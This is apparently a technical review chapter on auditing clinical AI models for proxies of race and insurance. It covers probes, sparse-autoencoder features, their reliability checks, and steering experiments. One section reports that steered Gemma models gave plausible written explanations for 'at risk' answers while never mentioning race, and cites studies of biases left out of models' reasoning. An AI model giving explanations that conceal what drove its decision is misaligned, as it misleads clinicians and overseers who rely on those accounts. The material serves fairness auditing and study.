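### Race in medical images

Networks can detect a patient's race much more accurately than their insurance. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), networks trained to detect race reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including images from hospitals that had supplied no training data, and 0.81 on mammograms. By contrast, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists asked to judge race from 480 chest X-rays did only slightly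 better than guessing.

Gichoya and colleagues tested many possible explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with 0.65. The networks stayed accurate on images with no finding and on images from which the researchers had removed bone density information. In most cases the networks did nearly as well with one square of a 3 × 3 grid as with the whole image, and they did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

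They could not identify any feature that explained the result. Later work points to how hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite research that found the view from which an image is taken to be a major contributor, and other research that predicted race from the number of pixels at each grey level, without any anatomical structure. *RadDiff* (2026), which introduces a tool for describing in words how sets of radiology images differ, also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. However, Gichoya and colleagues still got accurate predictions when they trained on images from a single hospital location or a single type of equipment. This is evidence against differences between sites and machines as the explanation, although patients at one site can still be imaged with different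 views or exposures.

### From the images to a diagnostic model

Chen and colleagues trained their networks to predict insurance. Training a network to diagnose disease does not push it to detect insurance unless doing so helps with the diagnosis, so the network may discard the signal or leave it unused. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that insurance information biased any diagnosis.

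To test a diagnostic network, an auditor freezes its weights and fits a probe that predicts the protected attribute from the activations entering the final layer. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains that even an accurate probe does not establish that the network relies on the attribute. Suppose the last layer before the prediction has two neurons, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network's disease score is $x_1 + x_2$, while $x_1 - x_2$ tends to be positive for patients of one race and negative for another. Patients with activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) then get the same disease score, 4, but a probe can still tell them apart, because $x_1 - x_2$ is 2 for the first and −2 for the second. Kim and colleagues found in practice that how easily they could read an attribute was a poor guide to how much the diagnoses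 depended on it.

The score also needs a baseline from a network never trained for diagnosis. Kim and colleagues fitted linear probes to six frozen networks, four of them trained only on everyday pictures, and separated Black from White patients with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.90. A probe can therefore predict race from a network's activations even if training on X-rays did not add that information. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Glocker and colleagues found race about as readable in single-disease X-ray networks as in a network trained on ordinary photographs.

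Sutariya and Petersen tested whether altering chest X-rays would make race harder to read. They trained a network to diagnose disease from one frontal image per patient in MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and fitted a race classifier to its activations. They then repeated this with images altered in one of three ways: blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping to a rectangle around the lungs, or evening out local contrast. The table gives the average AUCs over five runs.

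| | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Lungs masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Lungs cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Contrast evened | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Even with unaltered images, race was far less readable here than in the networks Gichoya and colleagues had trained to predict it. The alterations made little difference on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, masking and cropping both lowered the race score, but masking also clearly worsened diagnosis.

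Sutariya and Petersen's results don't establish their conclusion that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning without harming diagnosis. They used CheXpert only for evaluation, so the race classifier had presumably learned its cues from MIMIC-CXR, and a new one trained on cropped CheXpert images might recover race just as well. The test also measures only whether race can be predicted from the images, while a shortcut requires the diagnostic model to rely on that information. With cropping, the average gap between races in diagnostic AUC shrank from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but grew slightly on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.033 to 0.035.

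### When a probe finds nothing

A low score can result from a weak test. Jabbour and colleagues tried to predict race from the X-rays of 1,296 patients, 9% of them Black. They reached an AUC of only 0.66, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.79, and suspected that even this result came from correlations with other attributes such as age. Two years later, Gichoya and colleagues reached 0.91 or more on much larger collections. The two teams used different patients and training methods, so sample size may not be the only reason for the difference.

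An auditor can try the same procedure on an attribute known to be readable, but this mainly catches outright mistakes. For example, the small dataset that gave 0.66 for race gave 0.96 for sex. A probe may also miss an attribute because it is too simple for the pattern, as linear probes did with race in some X-ray models.

A probe can also fail because it receives only some of the final model's inputs, which is why Blier-Wong advises testing an embedding together with the ordinary variables. Suppose a hospital draws half its patients from a northern district and half from a southern one, and half the notes in each district mention a "family clinic". These clinics are public in the north and private in the south. The table gives made-up figures for the share of patients with public insurance.

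| | Note mentions a family clinic | Note doesn't mention one |
|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 20% |
| South | 20% | 80% |

Half the patients in each district have public insurance, and so do half of those whose notes mention a clinic. The district and the mention of a clinic each predict insurance status no better than chance (AUC 0.5), but together they reach an AUC of 0.8. A readmission model that received both the postcode and the text embedding could therefore infer insurance status, even though an auditor who examined only the embedding would find no sign of it.

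A small decision tree would find this pattern, but a linear probe would miss it even with both inputs, because a mention of a clinic raises the chance of public insurance in the north and lowers it in the south.

Some embeddings add no information at all, because an insurer computes them from variables it already has. If $A$ is the attribute, $X$ the existing variables and $Z = f(X)$ the embedding, then

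$$P(A \mid X, Z) = P(A \mid X)$$

Blier-Wong points out that such an embedding can still make a proxy easier to use. In the clinic example, one new number could mark both northern patients whose notes mention a clinic and southern patients whose notes don't. The number would add no information beyond the district and the note, but it would let a linear pricing model separate the two insurance groups. An auditor should therefore give the probe every input the final model receives, in the same form.

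## Finding candidate features and checking them against simpler methods

Once a probe has shown that an attribute can be read from a model's activations, dictionary features can suggest which cues the model associates with it. An auditor can look for these features by following the steps Ahsan and Wallace used to search two Gemma 2 language models for features related to race.

### From a layer to a shortlist

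The auditor first chooses a layer. In a language model such as Gemma 2, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Near the input, this vector mostly records which word is present. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) measured how this changes with depth in FlatASCEND, a small model that reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. At the input, 45.7% of dictionary features responded to only one kind of code, and the average feature responded to 2.9 kinds. By layer 6, the average feature responded to 29.9 kinds. A feature that combines several cues to a patient's background is therefore more likely to appear in the middle of a model than at the start.

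Ahsan and Wallace used the middle layers, 12 in the 2-billion-parameter model (2B) and 20 in the 9-billion-parameter one (9B). They could not find a feature in either layer that responded only to White race, because the candidates also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell". They found usable features in later layers, 19 and 31, and do not know why the two groups differ. An auditor who checked only the middle layer might have concluded that the models represent one group's race and not the other's.

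The auditor next decides whether to use a public dictionary or train one. Ahsan and Wallace took theirs from Gemma Scope, Google's free collection. Google had trained these dictionaries on the base models, but the audit concerned versions that had been further trained to follow instructions. When the models differ like this, the auditor should measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the audited model's activations on the notes used in the audit.

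A general dictionary may also have too few features for medical detail. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (*Resurrecting the Salmon*, 2025) trained dictionaries for the same two models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's. Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for doing no better than always predicting the average vector. But most of the training text came from medical entrance exams, which are written very differently from discharge summaries. An auditor who trains a dictionary should use the kind of text the audited model will receive.

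The dictionary gives about 16,000 feature strengths for every token, but race belongs to the patient, so the auditor has to reduce each record to a single list. Ahsan and Wallace kept each feature's highest strength anywhere in the record:

$$z_{ij} = \max_t z_{itj}$$

Here $z_{itj}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at token $t$ of record $i$. If a 1,000-token record activates a feature once, with a strength of 20, the maximum is 20 while the average is 0.02. The maximum preserves rare mentions, but it tends to rise with record length. A feature that is active by accident on one token in 2,000 would be active at least once in 22% of 500-token records and 78% of 3,000-token records. If one group's notes are longer, such a feature will seem to predict group membership, so the auditor should check how well length alone predicts group membership.

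The auditor then fits a probe to these lists with an L1 penalty on its weights. With $y_i = 1$ for Black patients and 0 for White patients, training minimises

$$-\sum_i \left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot z_i + c)$ is the predicted probability. The first sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second makes each unit of weight cost $\lambda$, so a feature keeps a weight of zero unless it improves the predictions by more than that. The features with the largest remaining weights form the shortlist. The auditor should put all features on a common scale first, because one with small strengths needs a larger weight to have the same effect. When two features carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, so a feature can be missing from the shortlist and still be related to the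 attribute.

Ahsan and Wallace fitted their probe to notes from MIMIC-III, a database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-CXR. They used one summary per adult patient and put different patients in the training and test sets. The table gives their descriptions, slightly shortened, of the five features that best predicted race in each model.

| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|
| African-American ethnicity | African-American ethnicity, and medical conditions |
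| Medication interactions, or patients' interactions with staff | Patient responsiveness and engagement |
| Diagnoses, symptoms or procedures | Family relationships |
| Age-related conditions, particularly dementia | Numbers in abbreviations, dosages and timestamps |
| People with authority or expertise, such as medical professionals | Medical terms or abbreviations |

Only the top feature in each model concerns race. The dementia feature might reflect an age difference between the groups, and most of the others are too broad to suggest any particular proxy.

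On its own, the top feature gave the AUCs of 0.63 and 0.72 mentioned earlier. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, which seems too few to explain those scores, but the answer depends on how many of the patients are Black. A mark that appears in a share $t$ of Black patients' notes and a share $f$ of White patients' notes has an AUC of

$$0.5 + \frac{t - f}{2}$$

If half the patients were Black and every mention of race were in a Black patient's note, $t$ would be 8.6% and the AUC only 0.54. If one patient in ten were Black, $t$ could be as high as 43%, for an AUC of about 0.72, and explicit mentions could account for the whole result. An auditor can test this by dropping the notes that mention race and recalculating the AUC, but Ahsan and Wallace do not report that figure.

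### Reading and relabelling the features

To learn what a feature responds to, the auditor reads the passages where it is most active. In the smaller Gemma model, the top feature responded strongly to "Black" and "African-American". It also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). Other passages that activated it described cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. The larger model's top feature had similar associations, as did a feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One of the passages that most strongly activated the gpt-oss-20b feature was about a patient's son who was in prison.

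An auditor can misread such passages in two ways. First, a token's activation vector also carries information from earlier in the note. If a note describes a Black patient and later mentions cocaine, the earlier description may keep the race feature active at the word "cocaine". The auditor can test for this by presenting the sentence about cocaine on its own, or in a note about a White patient. Second, the passages that activate a feature most strongly may not represent those that activate it weakly. O'Neill and colleagues therefore sampled passages from each tenth of a feature's range of activation strengths when they wrote its description.

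Public dictionaries often come with labels for their features, but these can mislead in a specialised field. Ahsan and Wallace started from the labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. One feature in the smaller model was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", and its top examples on Neuronpedia were about parts that need replacing. In discharge summaries, it was active on aortic and mitral valve replacements and on tube changes. Another, labelled as being about highway development, was active on "bypass" and other terms for blood flow and dialysis. An auditor who filtered the dictionary by its public labels would have discarded both features as irrelevant to medicine.

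To relabel a feature, Ahsan and Wallace asked a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to describe it based on the ten clinical passages that activated the feature most and ten that did not activate it. They then tested whether the description could be used to tell activating passages from non-activating ones, using fifteen passages from each third of the feature's range of activation strengths and an equal number that did not activate it.

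Ahsan and Wallace also used the new labels to widen the search to every feature whose label mentioned race or ethnicity. After removing false matches by hand, they had seven features in the smaller model and nine in the larger, which they later changed to test whether the models relied on them. One feature's label still referred to Russian patients, although a manual check showed that the feature responded to ethnicity in general, so even after relabelling an auditor has to read the passages behind any label that matters.

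### Dictionaries for health records and heart traces

Many hospital models read codes, measurements or waveforms instead of text. Researchers built dictionaries for several such models in 2026, and most of the features they describe are clinical. In FlatASCEND, Sainsbury and colleagues found a feature for high troponin (a sign of heart damage) together with a raised white cell count. Another feature responded to the combination of sedatives and opioids that ventilated patients receive.

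*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dictionary for intensive-care models that predict death, readmission and long stays. Each of its 1,280 entries specifies which measurements a pattern involves and when it occurs during the stay. Four clinicians judged the entries clinically plausible, with mean ratings of 4.07 to 4.40. For *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) trained 450 dictionaries on six models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The benchmark measures how well single features match 49 ECG properties, such as heart rate.

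None of these three projects set out to find features for race, sex, age or insurance. Duan and Qiu's 49 properties include no demographic ones. FlatASCEND receives no race codes, and Sainsbury and colleagues used race only to compare the accuracy of death predictions between groups. That comparison included 28 deaths among Black patients and 10 among Hispanic patients, too few for firm conclusions. A model without race codes could still reconstruct race from diagnoses, drugs and test results, and searching its dictionary might show how. FlatASCEND does receive codes for sex and age, so an auditor could first check whether the search finds those.

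Such a search might miss a weak signal spread over many codes. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted death from three descriptions of the same records: the dictionary features, the original activations, and simple counts of each code. The table gives the AUCs.

| Records used | Dictionary features | Original activations | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV intensive care, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
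| eICU intensive care, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT outpatients, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

Counting codes worked better than the dictionary on two of the three datasets. The dictionary had looked better on complete records (0.998 against 0.967 for the original activations on eICU), but those include events near death, such as orders for comfort care. The dictionary keeps only the 16 strongest features at each step, so it may capture conspicuous events and discard faint, widespread differences. Insurance status probably leaves such faint differences, as it did in chest X-rays.

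### How many features are real

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activation vectors from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, setting the number of features and the number active at once to the correct values. To see which true directions each SAE had recovered, they compared each true direction with the most similar direction in the SAE's dictionary. They measured similarity by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

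When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the top-k design recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common. When every feature was equally common, top-k recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK, which spreads the limit on active features across a batch of inputs, still recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features.

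The failure on rare features is a particular problem for protected attributes. If 4.3% of notes mention race, and each mention takes up two tokens of a 2,000-token note, only about one token in 23,000 refers to it. The artificial features appeared in anywhere from about one vector in 16 to one in 300,000, so race would be among the rarer ones. The Gemma Scope dictionaries did contain a race feature, perhaps because Google trained them on general text, which mentions race more often. An attribute that is rare in the training text could easily have no feature, even if the model represents it.

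Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on real activations, including those from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the model and layer that Ahsan and Wallace used. They compared these with partly random dictionaries, in which training could not freely change either the directions or the inputs that activate each feature. The partly random dictionaries did nearly as well on three standard tests:

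| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well a feature's label predicts when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The most successful baseline was itself partly trained, so these results do not mean that trained features are no better than noise. Each of its directions began at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point, which leaves room for a lot of learning in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance for one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and scores for changing facts fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6.

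Concept detection, however, was barely worse. At one setting, fixed random directions and a fully trained dictionary both scored 0.70 with a single feature. This test most resembles an auditor's search, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

A search over thousands of features can find a fairly high AUC by chance. In a rough calculation with 200 patients in each group, the AUC of a feature unrelated to race varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The best of 16,000 independent features like this would typically score above 0.6, close to the 0.63 of the smaller Gemma model's race feature. A larger sample reduces this problem, and a separate test set would reveal it, because the chosen feature's expected AUC on new patients would be 0.5.

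### Training the dictionary again

SAE training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, so runs with different seeds can produce different dictionaries from the same data. Sainsbury and colleagues trained with three seeds and found that only 21% of layer-6 features had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.7) in every run. They cite a figure of 30% for language models. In Duan and Qiu's dictionaries for ECGs from MIMIC-IV, the average similarity between matched features was only 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the model.

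The information the features carry together is more stable than the individual features. Duan and Qiu also compared the spaces spanned by the most active features, meaning all the vectors that can be built from them, and found overlaps of 0.70 to 0.78. For example, one run might produce a feature for public insurance and another for missed appointments, while a second run might produce one feature for publicly insured patients who miss appointments and another for those who attend. The two dictionaries could describe the same patients about equally well, but an auditor would name different proxies depending on the run. Where features do not recur, a finding about a group of related features is safer than one about a single feature.

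Stability also varies between models. Delisle and Tan (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) ranked features by how much removing each one worsened a language model's predictions of the next word. In five of the ten models, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run. They trace this to a few extremely large activation values, which put most of the variation along one direction that each run rebuilds from a different set of features. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top features that recurred to at least 73% in the affected models.

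The two Gemma 2 models were exceptions, with 87% and 92% of their top 50 features recurring without any correction. This is only indirect reassurance about the race features, because Delisle and Tan trained their own dictionaries instead of using Gemma Scope's, and a feature that matters for predicting the next word may have nothing to do with race.

### Probes and single neurons as competitors

Dictionary features, like the embeddings that Blier-Wong describes, add no information about the attribute, but they could make the existing information easier for a simple classifier to use. Large comparisons, reviewed by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, have mostly found no such benefit. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations and on SAE features for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The SAE classifiers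 did not do better, even when data were scarce or labels noisy. When Wu and colleagues (2025) tested detection of 500 concepts, four simpler methods outperformed the SAE, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model. Peng and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to these findings by announcing in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

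Some studies did find an advantage for SAEs, and Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. The favourable studies compared SAEs with a classifier that used only the last token's activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues also let the baseline classifier combine information from all tokens, the SAE's apparent advantage shrank. An auditor who takes each feature's maximum over a whole record should therefore give the baseline classifier the whole record too.

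The features may also need to be compared with the individual numbers in the activation vector. For each ECG measurement, Duan and Qiu selected the best single number and the best single SAE feature on training data, then tested both on new patients. The activation numbers had the higher average correlation with the measurements in all six models (0.30 to 0.42, against 0.27 to 0.34 for the SAE features). Features from random dictionaries came last in every model. However, changing the top five SAE features for a measurement disturbed unrelated measurements less than changing the top five activation numbers, when both changes had the same effect on the chosen measurement. This second comparison covered only five of the models, and between 5 and 15 of the 49 measurements in each.

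In late 2026 several researchers argued that language models already have interpretable parts, which would make a dictionary unnecessary. They study MLP neurons, the hidden units inside each layer. The layer adds the combined output of these neurons to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

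The usual objection to using neurons as features is that one neuron responds to many unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

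In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations count separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that a model kept most of its performance when only the most active neurons remained switched on. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated that test on 23 open models. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so even if each neuron is readable, an auditor of a large model has far more of them to read.

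In a proxy search, neurons have a practical advantage over sparse autoencoder features because they are already part of the audited model. Using them requires no second network and avoids reconstruction error and dependence on a dictionary's seed. The auditor can follow the same procedure, taking each neuron's highest and lowest value within a record and fitting the same penalised probe. But even a neuron that responds clearly to an attribute may not capture all of the model's information about it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and information about a patient's race may be spread just as widely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers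 trained on labels. If race labels are available, an ordinary probe will therefore probably detect race better than a few neurons chosen by their descriptions.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from describing models completely in terms of their components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now gives more weight to work with nearer-term uses in safety, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

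### Known attributes, unknown proxies

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but argue that the experiments tested the wrong task. In those experiments, the researcher names a concept and the method has to detect or produce it. They argue that an SAE is more useful when the researcher cannot name the concept in advance, for example when asking what makes people click on a headline. They list fairness audits among the uses.

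A proxy search involves both measuring a known concept and finding unknown ones. Race is a known concept, so the evidence favours an ordinary probe for measuring how readable it is. The dictionary could help find the unknown cues that a model associates with race. The worked case fits this division. Its race features were mediocre detectors, scoring 0.63 and 0.72. The classifiers of Adam and colleagues reached 0.83 and 0.78 on redacted notes, although those were different notes and the classifiers were built for the task. The dictionary added the list of associations, including cocaine and incarceration.

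Simpler methods can also produce such lists. An auditor could predict race from word counts and list the words with the largest weights. This would show how the groups' notes differ, but not how the model uses those differences. The auditor could also score every token with a race probe and read the highest-scoring passages. The probe reads the model's activations, but because it is trained on race labels, it may combine any cues that differ between the groups, even if the model represents them separately.

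Because SAE training uses no race labels, a single feature that responds to both "African-American" and cocaine is better evidence that the model itself connects them. It isn't conclusive, because an SAE can use fewer active features by merging concepts that often occur together. O'Neill and colleagues raise this concern about the L1 penalty. Similar features appear in three models, which makes it less likely that the feature is an accident of one dictionary. Merging could still explain all three, since the same concepts may occur together in the text used to train all three dictionaries.

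The method also found less than "discovering unknowns" might suggest. The search ranked features by how well they predicted race, and the labels of the informative ones already mentioned race. The associations came from reading the passages that activated those features, not from separate features for each proxy. In the readmission example, the dictionary might have features for poor neighbourhoods, missed appointments and negative descriptions, but none for insurance. The probe could still shortlist all three, but the auditor would have to recognise what they have in common.

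An empty shortlist is weaker evidence than a failed probe, because the dictionary may have missed the relevant features. To check, the auditor can compute $h - \hat{h}$, the part of each activation vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and fit a probe to it. If the probe can predict insurance from this remainder, the dictionary has left out some of the signal. Once the search suggests a proxy, such as incarceration, the auditor knows which concept to test and no longer needs the dictionary. The auditor can count how often the concept appears in each group's notes and measure how well a probe can detect it.

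### Checks for a candidate feature

The table lists checks that address these doubts and applies them to the worked case.

| Check | How to carry it out | Race features of Ahsan and Wallace |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the attribute in new patients | Select features on one set of patients and score them on another. Repeat the whole search with labels shuffled between patients | Separate training and test patients; no shuffled search reported |
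| It adds to the obvious cues | Drop records that state the attribute, and compare the feature with record length and age | Not reported |
| It holds up against simpler methods | Compare it with word or code counts, the best single neuron, and a probe on the original activations, all using the same records | Not reported |
| It beats a random dictionary | Repeat the search with directions fixed at random | Not reported |
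| Its label is accurate | Use the label to predict activity in new passages from the field, including near misses such as "white blood cell" | Relabelled and tested on clinical notes |
| It recurs | Retrain with other seeds, or search another dictionary for the same model | Similar features in three models; no test with other seeds |

Most features will detect an attribute less well than a probe on the full activations. This is a minor failure, since the auditor can report the probe's score to show how readable the attribute is and use the feature to help explain that score. It is more serious if a feature does no better than the best one from a random dictionary, because it may be on the shortlist by chance. If a feature does not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with another seed, the auditor can check whether a group of features in the new dictionary covers the same direction.

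Labels need particular care because the rest of the audit depends on them. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label as weak if it comes only from selected passages that activate the feature, and as moderate if the label also predicts activity in unseen passages. For stronger evidence, the label must hold up against difficult counterexamples and distinguish the feature from similar ones. Counterexamples for a race feature could include notes about cocaine use by White patients and notes about Black patients that don't mention drugs or prison. If the feature is active in the first set and inactive in the second, "African-American ethnicity" is the wrong label.

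None of these checks tests whether the model's predictions rely on the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues say that claiming a feature has a role in the model's computation requires at least an intervention in which changing the feature changes the output as predicted.

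## Testing whether a feature or circuit drives the prediction

A feature can separate Black from White patients and still have no influence on a model's answers. To check, an auditor can steer or ablate the feature and compare the output before and after. Activation patching is another test, which copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another. For example, an auditor can copy activations from a sentence about a man into a request to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis.

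### Why a correlated feature can be inert

In the two-neuron network described earlier, a probe could tell patients apart by a difference that did not affect the disease score. A dictionary feature could likewise identify publicly insured patients perfectly without changing the score, if the later layers' weights cancel out its contributions to different neurons.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. They score both using the words that the feature's direction makes more likely. The input score is high if those words match the text that activates the feature, and the output score is high if they match what the model writes when the feature's activation is increased. In Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered the text far better. Features with high input scores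 had little effect, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

A feature that predicts race may not drive the model's prediction, so an auditor's shortlist of such features is only a list of candidates. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features most correlated with a behaviour were not the best ones for changing it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) ablated features in Gemma 2 9B, choosing them either by their estimated effect on the output or by correlation. Ablating features chosen by effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise the demographics of names. For bias related to education, however, features chosen by correlation worked better.

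### Steering a model towards one race

Ahsan and Wallace used steering to test the feature that best predicted Black patients in each Gemma 2 model. If $r$ is the number of that feature, they changed its strength to

$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha z_{\max}$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the strength of the most active feature for that input and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The decoder then turned the altered list into a new activation vector:

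$$h' = b + Dz' = \hat{h} + \alpha z_{\max} d_r$$

where $d_r$ is the feature's direction. If the most active feature has a strength of 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.03, the race feature rises by 3. The formula also replaces the original vector $h$ with the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{h}$, which could change the output by itself. An auditor can measure that side effect by running the model with $\alpha$ set to zero.

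Ahsan and Wallace ran the test on 500 summaries of hospital stays. They prompted the model to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain its answer. They then compared the answers with and without steering, and repeated the test with a feature for White patients.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of "at risk" answers, feature for Black patients | +0.51 | +0.80 |
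| Change in share of "at risk" answers, feature for White patients | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Answers that named the patient as Black after steering | 100% | 78% |
| Answers that named the patient as White after steering | 80% | 100% |

In the smaller model, steering towards Black identity added about 255 "at risk" answers among the 500 patients. In the larger model it added about 400.

Ahsan and Wallace chose $\alpha$ on 100 other summaries by looking for a high share of "at risk" answers relative to perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, so these effects are close to the largest that steering could produce. The choice of $\alpha$ can't explain the contrast between the two features, since the larger model's feature for White patients had little effect even with an $\alpha$ of 0.9, compared with 0.06 for the feature for Black patients. But the comparison isn't exact, because the features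 for White patients came from later layers, which leave the model less computation in which to use them.

A bigger problem is that the feature for Black patients also responds to passages about violence, so raising it may add information about violence as well as race. An auditor could check this by steering with a feature that responds to violence but not race, or by writing "African-American" into the unsteered notes. The prompt also required the model to name a race before it assessed the risk, so some of the effect may have come from the words it had just written.

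The experiment is good evidence that the feature can change an answer about violence, but it doesn't show how often this happens for ordinary patients. Ablating race features barely changed the same models' answers on more realistic clinical tasks.

### Explanations that leave race out

Ahsan and Wallace also searched both models' written explanations for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In one example, the unsteered model found nothing in the note to suggest belligerence. After steering, it answered "Yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A doctor could find those reasons plausible and would have no way of knowing that the only change was to a race feature.

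A word search could miss an indirect reference to race, but other work that did not use steering has also found racial biases that models don't mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, looking for biases that were missing from their written reasoning. Five models had such a bias associated with Black-sounding names. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors more often than any other model, yet its only unmentioned biases in hiring concerned race. The effects were modest, at 3–5%. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found effects of 6–12% on the same data, and that written reasoning reduces the bias. Asking a model to explain its decision may therefore make it somewhat fairer, but an auditor can't treat an explanation that omits race as evidence that race played no part.

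### Steering outside the normal range

Suppose a race feature's strength $z$ ranges from 0 to 8 in real notes, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU($z$ − 10) and adds the result to a belligerence score. The neuron outputs zero for every real patient. If an auditor steers the feature to 20, the neuron outputs 10 and the score rises by 10. The auditor has found a real connection in the model's weights, but it has never affected a real patient's score.

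*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such a connection a hidden pathway. Let $\mathcal{S}_K$ be the set of activation vectors that the model produces for real inputs of class $K$. An altered vector meant to represent that class is divergent if

$$\hat{h}_{\to K} \notin \mathcal{S}_K$$

Divergence can be harmless, but it can also mislead researchers by switching on units or directions that are inactive on natural inputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching succeeded through a dormant parallel pathway, and a reply by Wu and colleagues disputing how common this is. The paper's own benchmark takes real models and adds pathways that have no effect on the test prompts. Because the researchers know which interventions work through the added pathways, they can measure how well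 a detector identifies those interventions.

Steering far outside a feature's normal range can show that a model is able to turn a direction into a certain output, but not that it does so on ordinary inputs or how large the effect would be. To test both, an auditor can record how strongly the feature activates in real notes about Black patients and steer only within that range. Ahsan and Wallace do not compare the strengths they add with the feature's usual range. Small changes also make the results easier to interpret, because patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed this in work that *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reviews.

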